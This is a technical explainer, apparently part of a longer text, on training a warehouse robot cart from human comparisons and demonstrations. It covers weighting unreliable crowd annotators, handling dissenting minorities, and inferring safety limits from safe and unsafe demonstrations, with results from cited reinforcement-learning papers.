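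Throughout step 4, the agent also keeps learning from the expert's recordings. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out that this requires knowing the expert's actions, so video alone wouldn't be enough.

The method beat pure imitation in eight of nine games, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The advantage was greatest where rewards were hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. If no clip shows progress, an annotator has no useful basis for choosing one. The expert's five recorded games of Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes to play, while all 6,800 comparisons would take around nine hours.

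In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons beat one with all 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. The first agent's data represents about 3 hours of human time, including 84 minutes of recorded play, compared with about 9 hours for the second. Most of these experiments used the scripted annotator, so the savings with real people are less certain.

Demonstrations helped little in most of the other games and could do harm. In the racing game Enduro, the expert played relatively poorly, and the demonstrations held the agent back. Some runs also added automatic labels that ranked every clip of the expert above every clip of the early agent. This helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy. With newcomers' recordings, this ranking would be wrong more often, since a clip of a newcomer hitting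 the frame would rank above a clip of a clean pass by the cart.

For the warehouse, this suggests having the trained drivers record a short set of demonstrations and the newcomers make comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues tried roughly this when they paired the expert's recordings with the contractors' labels. The combination worked about as well as the scripted annotator in most games, but it produced the passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge. The demonstrations got the agent past the exploration problem but did not correct the goal that the annotators had taught it.

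### Using crowd labels only to steer exploration

Another design prevents crowd labels from defining the goal at all. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, call theirs Human Guided Exploration, or HuGE. Somebody specifies the goal as a state to reach, such as the cart standing on the far side of the doorway, and the crowd only helps the robot find its way there. Training repeats four steps:

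1. Show people two states that the robot has reached, and ask which is closer to the goal.
2. Use the answers and the Bradley–Terry formula to train a network that estimates each state's distance d from the goal.
3. Pick a state that the robot has already reached, with probability proportional to exp(−α·d). Send the robot back there, then let it move at random to discover new states.
4. Train the policy on everything the robot did. If it went from one state to another, its actions are an example of how to get there, even if it was trying to go somewhere else.

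Step 4, hindsight relabelling, uses no human judgements. If the cart ends up beside a shelf, the recording serves as an example of how to reach the shelf. Once random movement has taken the cart through the doorway, the recording also serves as an example of how to get through it.

Wrong labels therefore mostly slow learning. Suppose they give a dead end an estimated distance to the goal of 1, and the correct spot in front of the doorway a distance of 2. If these are the only two choices, the cart still explores from the correct spot 27% of the time when α is 1, but only 0.7% of the time when α is 5. A low α is safer with unreliable annotators but makes less use of good ones. In simulations with heavily corrupted labels, HuGE took longer but still learned the task. A policy trained with the same labels as its reward can get stuck at the dead end permanently.

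Torne and colleagues tested HuGE with 109 non-experts in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 labels. A simulated robot had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. Most annotators needed less than two minutes for the recommended 30 labels. HuGE learned the task and did better with the crowd's labels than with labels from a simple scripted reward. It also did better than with 1,670 labels from four people, but the crowd supplied 60% more labels, so the gain may not come from having more annotators. The volunteers were acquaintances of the project's collaborators, and most had a university education.

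HuGE can also turn demonstrations into comparisons by assuming that later states in a recording are closer to the goal than earlier ones. A recording of 100 steps contains 101 states, so it gives 5,050 comparisons without any labelling. The assumption is more reliable for a trained driver than for a newcomer, who may back away from the doorway several times.

GEAR, a follow-up system that Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) describe in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, lets a robot learn without someone returning it to its starting point after each attempt. The robot travels back and forth between the start and the goal, and GEAR chooses only intermediate states that the robot can probably reach from where it is. A real wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room from about ten demonstrations and 453 labels, which came from 40 online workers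 over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl from ten demonstrations and 200 labels from 22 workers. In a similar simulated experiment, workers received 50 cents for answering 12 questions, which took about two minutes.

Balsells and colleagues also compared expert and non-expert annotators directly, on a simulated task of moving between four rooms:

| Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|
| 66 online workers | 445 |
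| 29 people, mostly from computer science and robotics | 752 |
| One person without that background | 327 |
| One person who knew the project well | 341 |

GEAR learned successfully from all four sources, and non-expert feedback didn't reduce its performance. However, the researchers had screened the online workers by including four questions with known answers among the 12 they asked, and they excluded 12 of the original 78 workers for failing to meet the requirements.

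Experts also had little chance to do better on this task, because anyone who can read a floor plan can tell which of two positions is closer to a room. The result supports using crowds for simple questions about progress, but it provides little evidence about harder ones, such as whether the cart passed a person too closely for its speed.

HuGE and GEAR don't collect answers to that kind of question, which limits their use for safety. Balsells and colleagues warn that exploration on a real robot can be dangerous. Wrong labels waste time, which means more random movement near people and door frames. The learned route can also be unsafe. If the cart first gets through the doorway by scraping along the frame, hindsight relabelling treats the scrape as a correct way to reach the other side, and people who are asked only which position is closer to the goal can't object to it.

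## Estimating which annotators to trust

Some annotators judge behaviour better than others, but a reward model that weights every answer equally counts a guess as much as an informed judgement.

The usual remedy is to add a rationality parameter, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B; β) = exp(β·R_A) / (exp(β·R_A) + exp(β·R_B))

An annotator with β = 0 guesses, and one with a high β nearly always picks the better clip. If clip A's total reward is 1 higher than clip B's, an annotator with β = 3 chooses A about 95% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 about 62% of the time. Accuracy also depends on how far apart the rewards are, since it is easier to tell a clean pass from a crash than from a light brush. With a gap of 3, the annotator with β = 0.5 is right 82% of the time.

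During training, β sets how strongly an answer changes the reward model. If the model currently rates two clips equally, an answer from the first annotator pushes the clips' rewards apart six times as strongly as an answer from the second.

### How many votes equal one expert

If annotators' errors are independent, the majority vote of five who are each right 75% of the time is correct about 90% of the time. If each is right only 62% of the time, it takes roughly 45 votes to match one annotator who is right 95% of the time. At the warehouse's pay rates, 45 newcomers' votes would cost nine times as much as one trained driver's answer. On the easier question, where the gap is 3, the majority vote of five newcomers is right 95% of the time and costs the same as one driver's answer, although the driver would almost never get that question wrong.

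Errors that annotators share limit how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose a bad camera angle makes everyone misjudge the same tenth of the recordings. Five annotators who are each right 75% of the time on the rest would give a correct majority on 81% of all recordings. A thousand would get close to 90%, which is the most that adding annotators could achieve.

### Inferring accuracy without known answers

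The direct way to measure accuracy is to ask questions that an expert has already answered, as Uni-RLHF's filter did. Expert answers are expensive, but you can learn a lot without them. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate individual observers' error rates in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response.

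The information comes from how often people agree. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo watch the same recordings and say whether the cart touched the frame. Their errors are independent, and each is equally accurate on touches and clean passes. Rescale each person's accuracy a to x = 2a − 1, so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1. For any two people,

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = x₁ · x₂

If Ana agrees with Ben 74% of the time, Ana with Cleo 74% and Ben with Cleo 68%, the three products are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36. Ana's x is √(0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36) = 0.8, so her accuracy is 90%. Ben and Cleo are each 80% accurate.

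Dawid and Skene's method extends this to many annotators, and to people who miss touches more often than they raise false alarms. It works as follows:

1. Give every recording a provisional answer, such as the majority's.
2. Treat those answers as correct and work out how often each annotator says "touch" when there was a touch and when there wasn't. This table is the annotator's confusion matrix. Also note what share of recordings contain a touch.
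3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer k for every recording:

   P(k) ∝ π_k × product over annotators m of C_m(k, ℓ_m)

   where π_k is the share of recordings whose true answer is k, ℓ_m is what annotator m said, and C_m(k, ℓ_m) is how often m says that when the truth is k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose 20% of recordings contain a touch. One annotator catches 90% of touches and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean passes. Two others each catch 40% of touches and raise false alarms on 10% of clean passes. If the first says "touch" and the other two say "clean", the score for a touch is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.065, and the score for a clean pass is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.032. The probability of a touch is then 67%, although the majority said there wasn't one. This probability is more useful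 than a yes-or-no label because the warehouse may want an inspector to look at any recording with even a 10% chance of a touch.

Agreement rates alone can't distinguish annotators who are mostly right from annotators who are mostly wrong. Ana, Ben and Cleo would agree just as often if they were right 10%, 20% and 20% of the time. Ruling out that they are mostly wrong requires either assuming that most annotators beat guessing or checking their answers to a handful of expert-labelled questions. Measuring one person's accuracy takes more questions. For someone who is right 75% of the time, 20 known questions leave a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and 100 leave about 4.

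Expert answers can also provide the initial estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples to set the initial confusion matrices and class shares, then refined them with the steps above. Its two annotators were language models. Their agreement rate is a single number, which isn't enough to determine two accuracies, so the human labels supplied information that agreement alone couldn't.

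The weak point is the assumption that annotators make errors independently. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends a similar assumption by arguing that online workers are usually strangers in different places and don't influence each other. But strangers can still make the same mistake when a recording has a bad camera angle, and the calculation then treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Expert-labelled questions help only if they include the recordings that the whole crowd gets wrong. The steps are also not guaranteed, in general, to end at the best solution. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves guarantees for one version of the method, but also finds pitfalls when comparing it with majority voting.

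### What reliability estimates add in practice

For comparisons, the same idea can estimate each annotator's β along with the rewards. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two real crowds, 4,091 people who judged which of two faces was older and 624 who judged which of two passages was harder to read. Estimating β raised the share of pairs ordered correctly from 79.0% to 79.2% for faces and from 68.0% to 69.6% for passages.

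These gains are small, but the team that collected the face data had already removed annotators who failed easy questions with known answers. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, methods that ignored reliability got much worse, while their own did not. Estimating β therefore looks most useful for an unscreened crowd.

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) used agreement between annotators to weight their answers in reinforcement learning. Their method computes the covariance between each pair of annotators' answers, derives a weight for each person from these covariances, and takes a weighted vote. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people who mostly erred on 15% to 40% of questions, close to the 12% to 37% an earlier study found in real people. The weighted vote beat the simple majority in about 90% of crowds, usually by less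 than 4 percentage points. It helped most when some members were much better than others.

In one crowd, the weighted vote beat the majority vote by about 4 points, and simulated robots trained on the weighted labels also performed better than those trained on majority labels. Chhan and colleagues dropped the two best and two worst of ten runs and averaged the other six, so their results show less variation than a user would see. The method also requires every crowd member to answer every question. Fifteen people could instead have labelled fifteen times as many different pairs, and the study doesn't compare the two approaches.

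### Reliability that depends on the question

One β per person is too simple for the warehouse, because the inspector is better at judging contact with the frame and the engineer is better at judging whether a load will tip. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) account for such differences by letting β vary with the pair of clips as well as the person.

The experiment used four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task and increasingly random outside it. A standard algorithm, PEBBLE, learned a reward model from their comparisons while it trained the policy. Each comparison was made by a randomly chosen teacher in one condition and by the teacher with the highest β for that comparison in the other. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

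| Task | Random teacher | Most reliable teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 396 ± 338 | 756 ± 334 |
| Making a two-legged robot walk | 259 ± 186 | 890 ± 95 |

The walking result is clear even with five runs. The pole-balancing result is much less certain, because runs within the same condition differed by about as much as the averages of the two conditions did.

Both figures measure the benefit of knowing each teacher's reliability perfectly, since the algorithm received each teacher's true β for every question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say this isn't possible with real people, whose reliability is hidden. A warehouse could approximate this knowledge by sending questions about contact to the inspector and questions about loads to the engineer, though job titles are only a rough guide to skill.

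Sometimes no annotator can judge both clips in a pair. If one clip shows a scrape and the other a wobbling load, the inspector understands only the scrape and the engineer only the load. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such pairs by choosing clips that resembled each other. Selecting for similarity alone lowered the pole-balancing score to 580, possibly because similar clips teach the model little. Combining similarity with the reward model's uncertainty gave 794 for balancing and 939 for walking, but differences this small could be due to chance.

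### Choosing whom to ask

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that a less reliable teacher can be more informative than a more reliable one, because the less reliable teacher's mistakes reveal how far apart two options are. Always asking the most reliable person is therefore not necessarily best, even when cost doesn't matter.

Suppose a clean pass is worth 2 more than a brush against the seal and 4 more than a full-speed crash. An annotator with β = 3 prefers the clean pass to either one more than 99% of the time, so their answers hardly distinguish a brush from a crash. An annotator with β = 0.5 prefers it to the brush 73% of the time and to the crash 88% of the time, so a few dozen answers to each question would begin to show that the crash is worse.

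This works only if β is known, as Barnett and colleagues assume, and if people make fewer mistakes as the gap grows. The second condition fails for a newcomer who sometimes clicks the wrong button, because those mistakes don't depend on what the clips show.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) added cost and timing to the choice of teacher. At each step, its algorithm either acts on its current beliefs or pays a teacher to compare two items, planning several steps ahead to decide whether the answer would justify the cost. In a simulated problem, the algorithm recommended papers from three conferences to a student and could consult three professors, whose judgement ranged from pure guesswork to near-perfect. It earned more when it could choose the professor than when it was given one at random, in which case it typically failed to find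 the best conference.

Even with good planning, asking a teacher isn't always worthwhile. In a second simulation, medical tests served as the teachers, and the task was to find the best of several vaccines while keeping infections low. A policy that vaccinated at random and never paid for a test scored slightly higher than the planning algorithm, though it never learned which vaccine worked best. Similarly, a warehouse operator who counts only this month's deliveries could conclude that safety labels aren't worth buying.

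Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β from answers. If a person picks the better of two items with probability P, then

β × (reward gap) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

A driver who is right 95% of the time has log-odds of 2.9, and a newcomer who is right 62% of the time has log-odds of 0.5. If both judged the same pair, the driver's β is about six times the newcomer's, whatever the gap is. In 100 simulations with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. An error of that size is small enough to tell a guesser from an expert but would make it hard to rank two decent annotators. A real person who sees the same pair forty times will probably repeat their first answer, so the estimate would have to use many different pairs with similar gaps.

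The planning is practical only for small problems because the algorithm tracks the probability of every possible set of rewards. With a neural reward model, it would have to approximate these probabilities.

### Choosing what to ask

A limited number of answers is more useful if the questions are about decisions that matter. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) combined choosing such questions with estimating trainers' reliability. After each episode, their algorithm picks the actions it is least sure were best and asks several trainers to mark each as right or wrong. It estimates every trainer's reliability as the marks come in.

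If a trainer's feedback is correct with probability C, each "right" they give an action multiplies its weight by C/(1 − C). That factor is 9 for a trainer who is correct 90% of the time and 1.5 at 60%. At 30% it is 0.43, so that trainer's approval lowers the action's weight.

The main test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the policy chooses insulin doses. Four simulated trainers were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The table shows the percentage of time blood glucose stayed in the healthy range over all 2,000 training episodes.

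| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having any feedback at all, and choosing the questions added 5 to 8 points. The figures describe safety during training, which few studies of feedback measure. Even under the best method, the child spent nearly half the time outside the healthy range, so this training should be done in a simulator.

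Choosing which questions to ask made almost no difference in a taxi game with many good routes. It helped more on icy grids where the only way through was a narrow gap.

Erskine and colleagues also tested the reliability estimates separately. An agent that assumed trainers were right 80% of the time did best when that was true and poorly when they were right less often. An agent that estimated the trainers' accuracy did well throughout. All the trainers were copies of a trained policy with errors added, so the results don't show how well the method works when people share a misunderstanding.

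### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Some methods try to limit the damage from wrong answers instead of choosing which annotators to trust. In an early example, Christiano and colleagues assumed that everyone answers at random 10% of the time. Among newer methods, RIME filters out comparisons that seem wrong, while MCP blends comparisons together so that a single bad label has less influence.

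In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) instead learn a trust value for each annotator together with the reward model. This value works like β but can be negative. An annotator who consistently gives the reverse of the right answer, perhaps because they confused the two buttons, is very informative once the reversal is detected. A negative value reverses those answers, while a value near zero gives a guesser's answers almost no weight.

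They tested this with four simulated annotators, one of whom always favoured the worse clip. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME succeeded about half as often, and MCP and PEBBLE almost never did. When that annotator guessed instead, every method learned and the gap narrowed. The first comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, since RIME and MCP weren't designed for annotators who are always wrong, and such people are presumably rarer than careless ones.

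Learning trust and reward together again allows the upside-down solution, in which every reward and every trust value is reversed. The predictions stay the same, but a policy trained on the reversed reward would seek out collisions. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with a reward of zero everywhere, so that the first update amounts to a vote among the annotators. In 200 small simulations with three reliable annotators and one reversed, training always found the right direction, but it never did with one reliable and three reversed. When the reward model started from large random values instead, training found the right direction only 36% of the time, even with a reliable majority.

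The method relies on the majority of annotators being right, rather than on trusting particular individuals. It would be sensible to check the direction of the inferred preferences against a few expert-labelled comparisons before training any policy on them.

### When the minority is right

Everything above assumes that annotators want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it. The formula has one reward function, R, so a person with different goals looks like a person who makes mistakes. If most newcomers prefer quick passes and a few prefer gentle ones, the few will get a low β even if their answers are perfectly consistent, and more data will only make that low estimate more precise.

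Differences in what people notice cause the same problem, with worse consequences for safety. Suppose 20 people label 1,000 recordings. In 100 of them someone is half hidden behind the door, and only three annotators notice. Those three mark the 100 recordings as unsafe, the other 17 mark them as safe, and nobody makes any other errors. Starting from the majority's answers, Dawid and Skene's method would rate the 17 as 100% accurate and the three as 90% accurate, when the reverse is true.

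A filter that drops the least accurate annotators would then remove the only people who saw the hazard. Negative trust could be worse, because if those three mostly received questions about such passes, the method would invert their answers and count their warnings as votes for the dangerous clip. Hosseini and colleagues themselves warn that inverting a dissenter's answers can override a valid preference.

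Choosing annotators by estimated reliability can make a mistaken estimate permanent. Once someone has a low β, the algorithm stops asking them and gets no evidence that would raise it. Freedman and colleagues point out that the estimates could be biased by seniority, education or cultural background, so that whole groups are seldom asked. For example, the algorithm could stop asking a night-shift worker who knows where people tend to stand in the dark.

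A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether dissenting annotators flagged the same recordings. If the three annotators had each raised false alarms on a random tenth of the recordings, all three would have flagged the same one about once in 1,000. They did so 100 times. This agreement is a good reason to have an inspector watch those recordings before anyone lowers the dissenters' weights.

Chhan and colleagues used such patterns to separate groups with different goals. They simulated 150 people watching clips of a one-legged robot, 110 who wanted it to run forward and 40 who wanted it to jump high. The weights from their method fell into two clusters, and a separate vote within each cluster recovered that group's preferences with an error of about 1% or less. Later in training, when the robot could do both, the clusters disappeared because the groups no longer disagreed about the clips.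 Annotators can therefore seem to agree simply because they haven't seen a case where speed and caution conflict.

Follow-up questions can help tell the causes of disagreement apart. Someone who guessed will often answer differently when shown the same pair a week later, while someone with a different goal will usually repeat their answer. If the majority overlooked a hazard, pointing out the person behind the door should change some of their answers. If they saw the person and still prefer the faster pass, the dispute is about how much risk is acceptable. Somebody at the warehouse then has to decide that openly, or the largest group's idea of safety will become the default.

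## Inferring safety limits from safe and unsafe demonstrations

Careful experts seldom show what happens at the edge of safe behavior, so a learner can't tell from their demonstrations whether an action is forbidden or just unused. In 20 hours of recordings, the two trained drivers never cross the striped loading bay beside the warehouse doorway or take the long way round behind the shelves. The recordings don't show that the bay is off limits because people step out of it without looking, whereas the long way is just slow.

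### Staying where the data are

The simplest response is to avoid everything unused. Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning, which lowers the estimated value of poorly covered actions, comes close to doing this by accident. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm acts as if it had to

maximise E[R̃(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ 0

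where R̃ is the return under whatever reward the dataset contains, right or wrong, and C counts the steps for which there are no data. They call this tendency to stay near the data the survival instinct.

A pessimistic algorithm differs from cloning because it takes later steps into account. Suppose a supervisor stopped some recordings just before a collision. A clone copies the commands that led up to the stop because they are in the data. The pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to whatever lies beyond the end of the recording, and training passes that low value back to the earlier commands.

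The survival instinct helps explain why zero or constant rewards often produce good policies on standard datasets. Li and colleagues trained several algorithms on recordings of a half-trained hopping robot, which stayed upright for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. They used the true reward and three wrong ones: zeros, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The table shows how many steps the robot stayed upright after training. ATAC is a provably pessimistic algorithm. For comparison, a policy trained to imitate the same data lasted 541 steps.

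| Reward used in training | ATAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 808 | 571 | 851 |
| Zero | 1,000 | 539 | 595 |
| Random | 999 | 595 | 447 |
| Reversed | 998 | 631 | 962 |

With ATAC, the robot stayed upright longest when trained on the wrong reward, perhaps because the true reward also rewards speed. CQL was much less reliable. When trained with zero reward, it kept a walking robot upright for only 105 steps, compared with 840 in the data.

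For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the final steps in which the robot fell. If they had left those steps in, falling would have been part of the data, and pessimism would have given no reason to avoid it. The safety guarantee therefore depends heavily on what the dataset contains:

- The data contain only safe states. The people who drove may have been unsafe, as long as somebody removes the unsafe steps afterwards.
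- At least one safe policy can get through an episode without leaving the data that remain.
- The data include everything that the best policy would do, so the coverage coefficient C* is finite.

With enough data and enough pessimism, the learned policy then rarely reaches an unsafe state, whatever the reward. For it to also do the task well under a wrong reward, policies that stay within the data must perform well, as they do when the data are recordings of an optimal driver.

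### A test with recorded costs

Li and colleagues tested the safety guarantee on 16 datasets from DSRL, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues. DSRL includes a reward and a cost for every step, so nobody has to infer what was unsafe. Methods that use those costs show what is possible with full information. One of them, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), is a network that predicts the next action from the recent steps, a target return and a cost limit, which the user can change after training.

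In their own test, Li and colleagues deleted every step with a cost above zero and ran ATAC on the rest. The table compares some of the resulting costs with those of the best method that used the full dataset, including its cost data. The cost limit is 1.

| Task | ATAC on filtered data | Best method using costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box, simple robot, easier version | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Pressing buttons, car, easier version | 1.25 | 1.60 |
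| Reaching goals, simple robot, harder version | 2.30 | 1.31 |
| Circling, simple robot, easier version | 2.79 | 0.69 (CDT) |
| Circling, car, harder version | 5.96 | 2.53 (CDT) |

ATAC stayed within the limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, compared with 7 for the best cost-using method on each task. This is impressive for an algorithm that doesn't use costs, although ATAC earned less reward on 11 tasks. Li and colleagues also chose its settings by running the policies in the simulator and preferring safe ones, which a warehouse couldn't do with a real cart.

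Performance was poor on the circling tasks, which give the most reward for driving close to a boundary and impose a cost for crossing it. Li and colleagues suspect that the datasets themselves are hard, since other methods struggled too. Another possible reason is that the filtered data stop at the boundary, where a small error is enough to cross it. CDT, which learned from recordings that included driving beyond the boundary, had lower costs on all four circling tasks.

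The survival instinct doesn't protect against an unsafe habit that remains in the data. If a third of the newcomers cut across the loading bay, the data cover the bay well, so pessimism doesn't discourage crossing it. If crossing also saves time, the reward favours it. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily correct such a bias. Deleting the crossings from the data would work, but someone would first have to know they were unsafe.

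Crowd data also make a wrong reward more harmful. In Li and colleagues' experiments, wrong rewards generally hurt performance on datasets that mixed many different policies, because a learned policy could stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. Data from two hundred newcomers would probably include even more bad behavior for a policy to copy.

### What an expert gives up

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as known and looks for constraints that would make the expert's choices sensible. This helps distinguish forbidden actions from ones the expert has no reason to take. If crossing the bay would save ten seconds and two good drivers never do it, they are giving up reward for some reason. They also avoid the long way round, but the lost time explains that.

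Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe one version. It learns a function φ(s, a) between 0 and 1 for how likely an action is to be safe in a given state. It chooses φ to make the expert's recordings as probable as possible under the model

P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) · φ(τ) / Z

where r(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory, φ(τ) is the product of φ over its steps, and Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)) · φ(τ) over all possible trajectories.

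Suppose there are three routes. Crossing the bay earns 3, the usual route earns 2 and the long way earns 0. The drivers take the usual route in all ten recordings.

| What φ forbids | Probability of the usual route | Probability of all ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | About 1 in 700,000 |
| The bay | 88% | 28% |
| The bay and the long way | 100% | 100% |

The recordings are far more probable if the bay is forbidden, which is the evidence that it is off limits. But the constraints that fit best also forbid the long way, which is legal. Many methods therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. Papadopoulos and Vouros note that an exact search through all combinations is intractable, though greedy shortcuts are available.

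Training alternates between a policy and the constraints:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraints. At first there are none, so the cart crosses the bay.
2. Compare it with the expert. Raise the cost of what the policy does and the expert doesn't, while keeping the expert's own steps within the limit.
3. Train the policy again under the new constraints, and repeat until it behaves like the expert.

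Steps 1 and 3 usually require the policy to try out actions, and its early versions break the rules that the method is meant to discover. This would be unacceptable on a real warehouse floor, so training needs a simulator.

### Why several limits fit

Even with unlimited recordings, different constraints can explain the same choices. The drivers might avoid the bay because carts may never enter it, because its floor is slippery, or because they must stay a metre away from the people who usually stand there. All three rules fit the recordings, but if the people stand somewhere else one day, a cart that has learned "never enter the bay" could drive too close to them.

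Demonstrations from new situations can rule out some of these explanations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and proposes an active method, which chooses the most informative ones. This method needs no examples of people breaking the constraint. At the warehouse, one recording of a trained driver passing the bay when it is empty would be more useful than another ten hours of the usual route.

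This inference assumes that people avoid a good route because of a rule. But a newcomer may avoid a narrow aisle because they can't steer through it. The algorithm would infer from the lost reward that the aisle is forbidden, and the cart would then be needlessly cautious there.

Newcomers who break a rule cause the opposite error. If φ is 0 in the bay, a recording that crosses it has zero probability, so one crossing in a hundred recordings rules out the correct constraint. Intermediate values of φ help when violations are rare. In the example with three routes, a bay that people cross in 1% of recordings gets a φ of about 0.004, which still strongly discourages the cart from crossing. If people cross it in a third of recordings, φ rises to 0.21, and at 71% the method would find no limit.

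*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumptions that all the experts are alike and that their reward is known. It groups similar recordings, learns a reward for each group, and infers the constraints that the groups share. This would help if one trained driver valued speed and the other a gentle ride. But newcomers differ from trained drivers in ability as well as in aims, so the method could mistake a newcomer's poor steering for a preference for wide aisles.

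### A limit on how good the unknown can look

Papadopoulos and Vouros identify two problems with judging whole trajectories. The first is that the policy can become too cautious. Because φ(τ) is a product, 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe give a score of only 0.37, and one very doubtful step can make the whole trajectory's score low. The second is that a large reward can outweigh real doubt about safety. A step with a φ of 0.5 halves a trajectory's weight, but an extra reward of 1 multiplies it by 2.7, so the cart may take a shortcut that is as likely to be unsafe as safe.

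Their algorithm, SafeQIL, doesn't try to recover the constraints. It learns a value for each action from a mixed reward

I(s) · r(s, a) + (1 − I(s)) · p

where I(s) estimates how likely the state is to be one that the expert would visit, r is the task reward and p is a penalty (zero or negative). A cart that gets knocked off course collects penalties until it returns to familiar ground, so it has a reason to recover. A method that condemns the whole run gives it no such reason.

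SafeQIL also limits the value of unfamiliar actions. For each unfamiliar state, it finds the closest state in the demonstrations and estimates the value, Q*, of what the expert did there. Training then reduces

(max(Q(s, a), Q*) − Q*)²

If Q* is 0.8 and crossing the bay has an estimated value of 0.95, training lowers that estimate towards 0.8. If the long way has a value of 0.6, this term doesn't change it. An unused action may therefore remain available, but it shouldn't have a higher estimated value than the expert's choice.

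The algorithm learns partly from the policy's own attempts, so it also needs a simulator or a setting where mistakes have minor consequences. Its only evidence of safety is resemblance to the demonstrations. If the newcomers supplied the demonstrations, their habit of crossing the bay would raise I(s) there, and the cart would receive the full task reward for crossing it too.

### Subtracting the unsafe behaviour

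Unsafe demonstrations show directly what to avoid, and organisations often have some already, such as recordings from vehicles that crashed. Methods that learn from them usually use two datasets without rewards or costs: a small set of runs known to be unsafe, and a large unlabelled mixture of safe and unsafe runs. The unsafe runs still achieve a good return. For example, a driver may get through the doorway fast but hit the frame.

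Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, treat this as a subtraction. Let d be how often each state and action appears. If a share α of the mixture U is unsafe behaviour N and the rest is safe behaviour P, then

d_P = (d_U − α · d_N) / (1 − α)

The share α is unknown, so SafeDICE uses the largest value that leaves no negative frequencies. This value equals the smallest ratio of d_U to d_N, which in this made-up example is 0.3, for contact with the frame.

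| Kind of step | Share of the mixture | Share of the unsafe runs | Inferred share of safe driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Clean passage through the doorway | 28% | 0% | 40% |
| Contact with the frame | 12% | 40% | 0% |

SafeDICE keeps the open-floor driving even though it also appears in unsafe runs. If safe drivers sometimes touch the frame too, the estimate of α will be slightly too high. If they touch it 5% as often as unsafe drivers do, the estimate of safe driving behavior is off by at most about 5%.

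A real dataset has too many states to count, so a network learns to tell the unsafe runs from the mixture. Call its output c, between 0 and 1. The score for each step is

log[ (1 − (1 + α)c) / ((1 − α)(1 − c)) ]

The part inside the logarithm is the weight the step should get. In the example, this is 1 for open floor, 1.43 for a clean passage and 0 for contact. SafeDICE adjusts the weights for where each step leads, then uses them for behavior cloning on the mixture.

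Jang and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, using 2,000 unlabelled runs for each task except Cartpole, which had 5,000. All the demonstrators were trained programs. The last four columns show average cost.

| Task | Labelled unsafe runs | Safe runs | Unsafe runs | Clone of the mixture | SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 80 | 72 | 317 | 184 | 155 |
| Walker | 10 | 56 | 378 | 152 | 69 |
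| Quadruped | 50 | 97 | 324 | 178 | 148 |
| Goal | 50 | 14 | 108 | 51 | 39 |
| Button | 50 | 12 | 166 | 98 | 71 |

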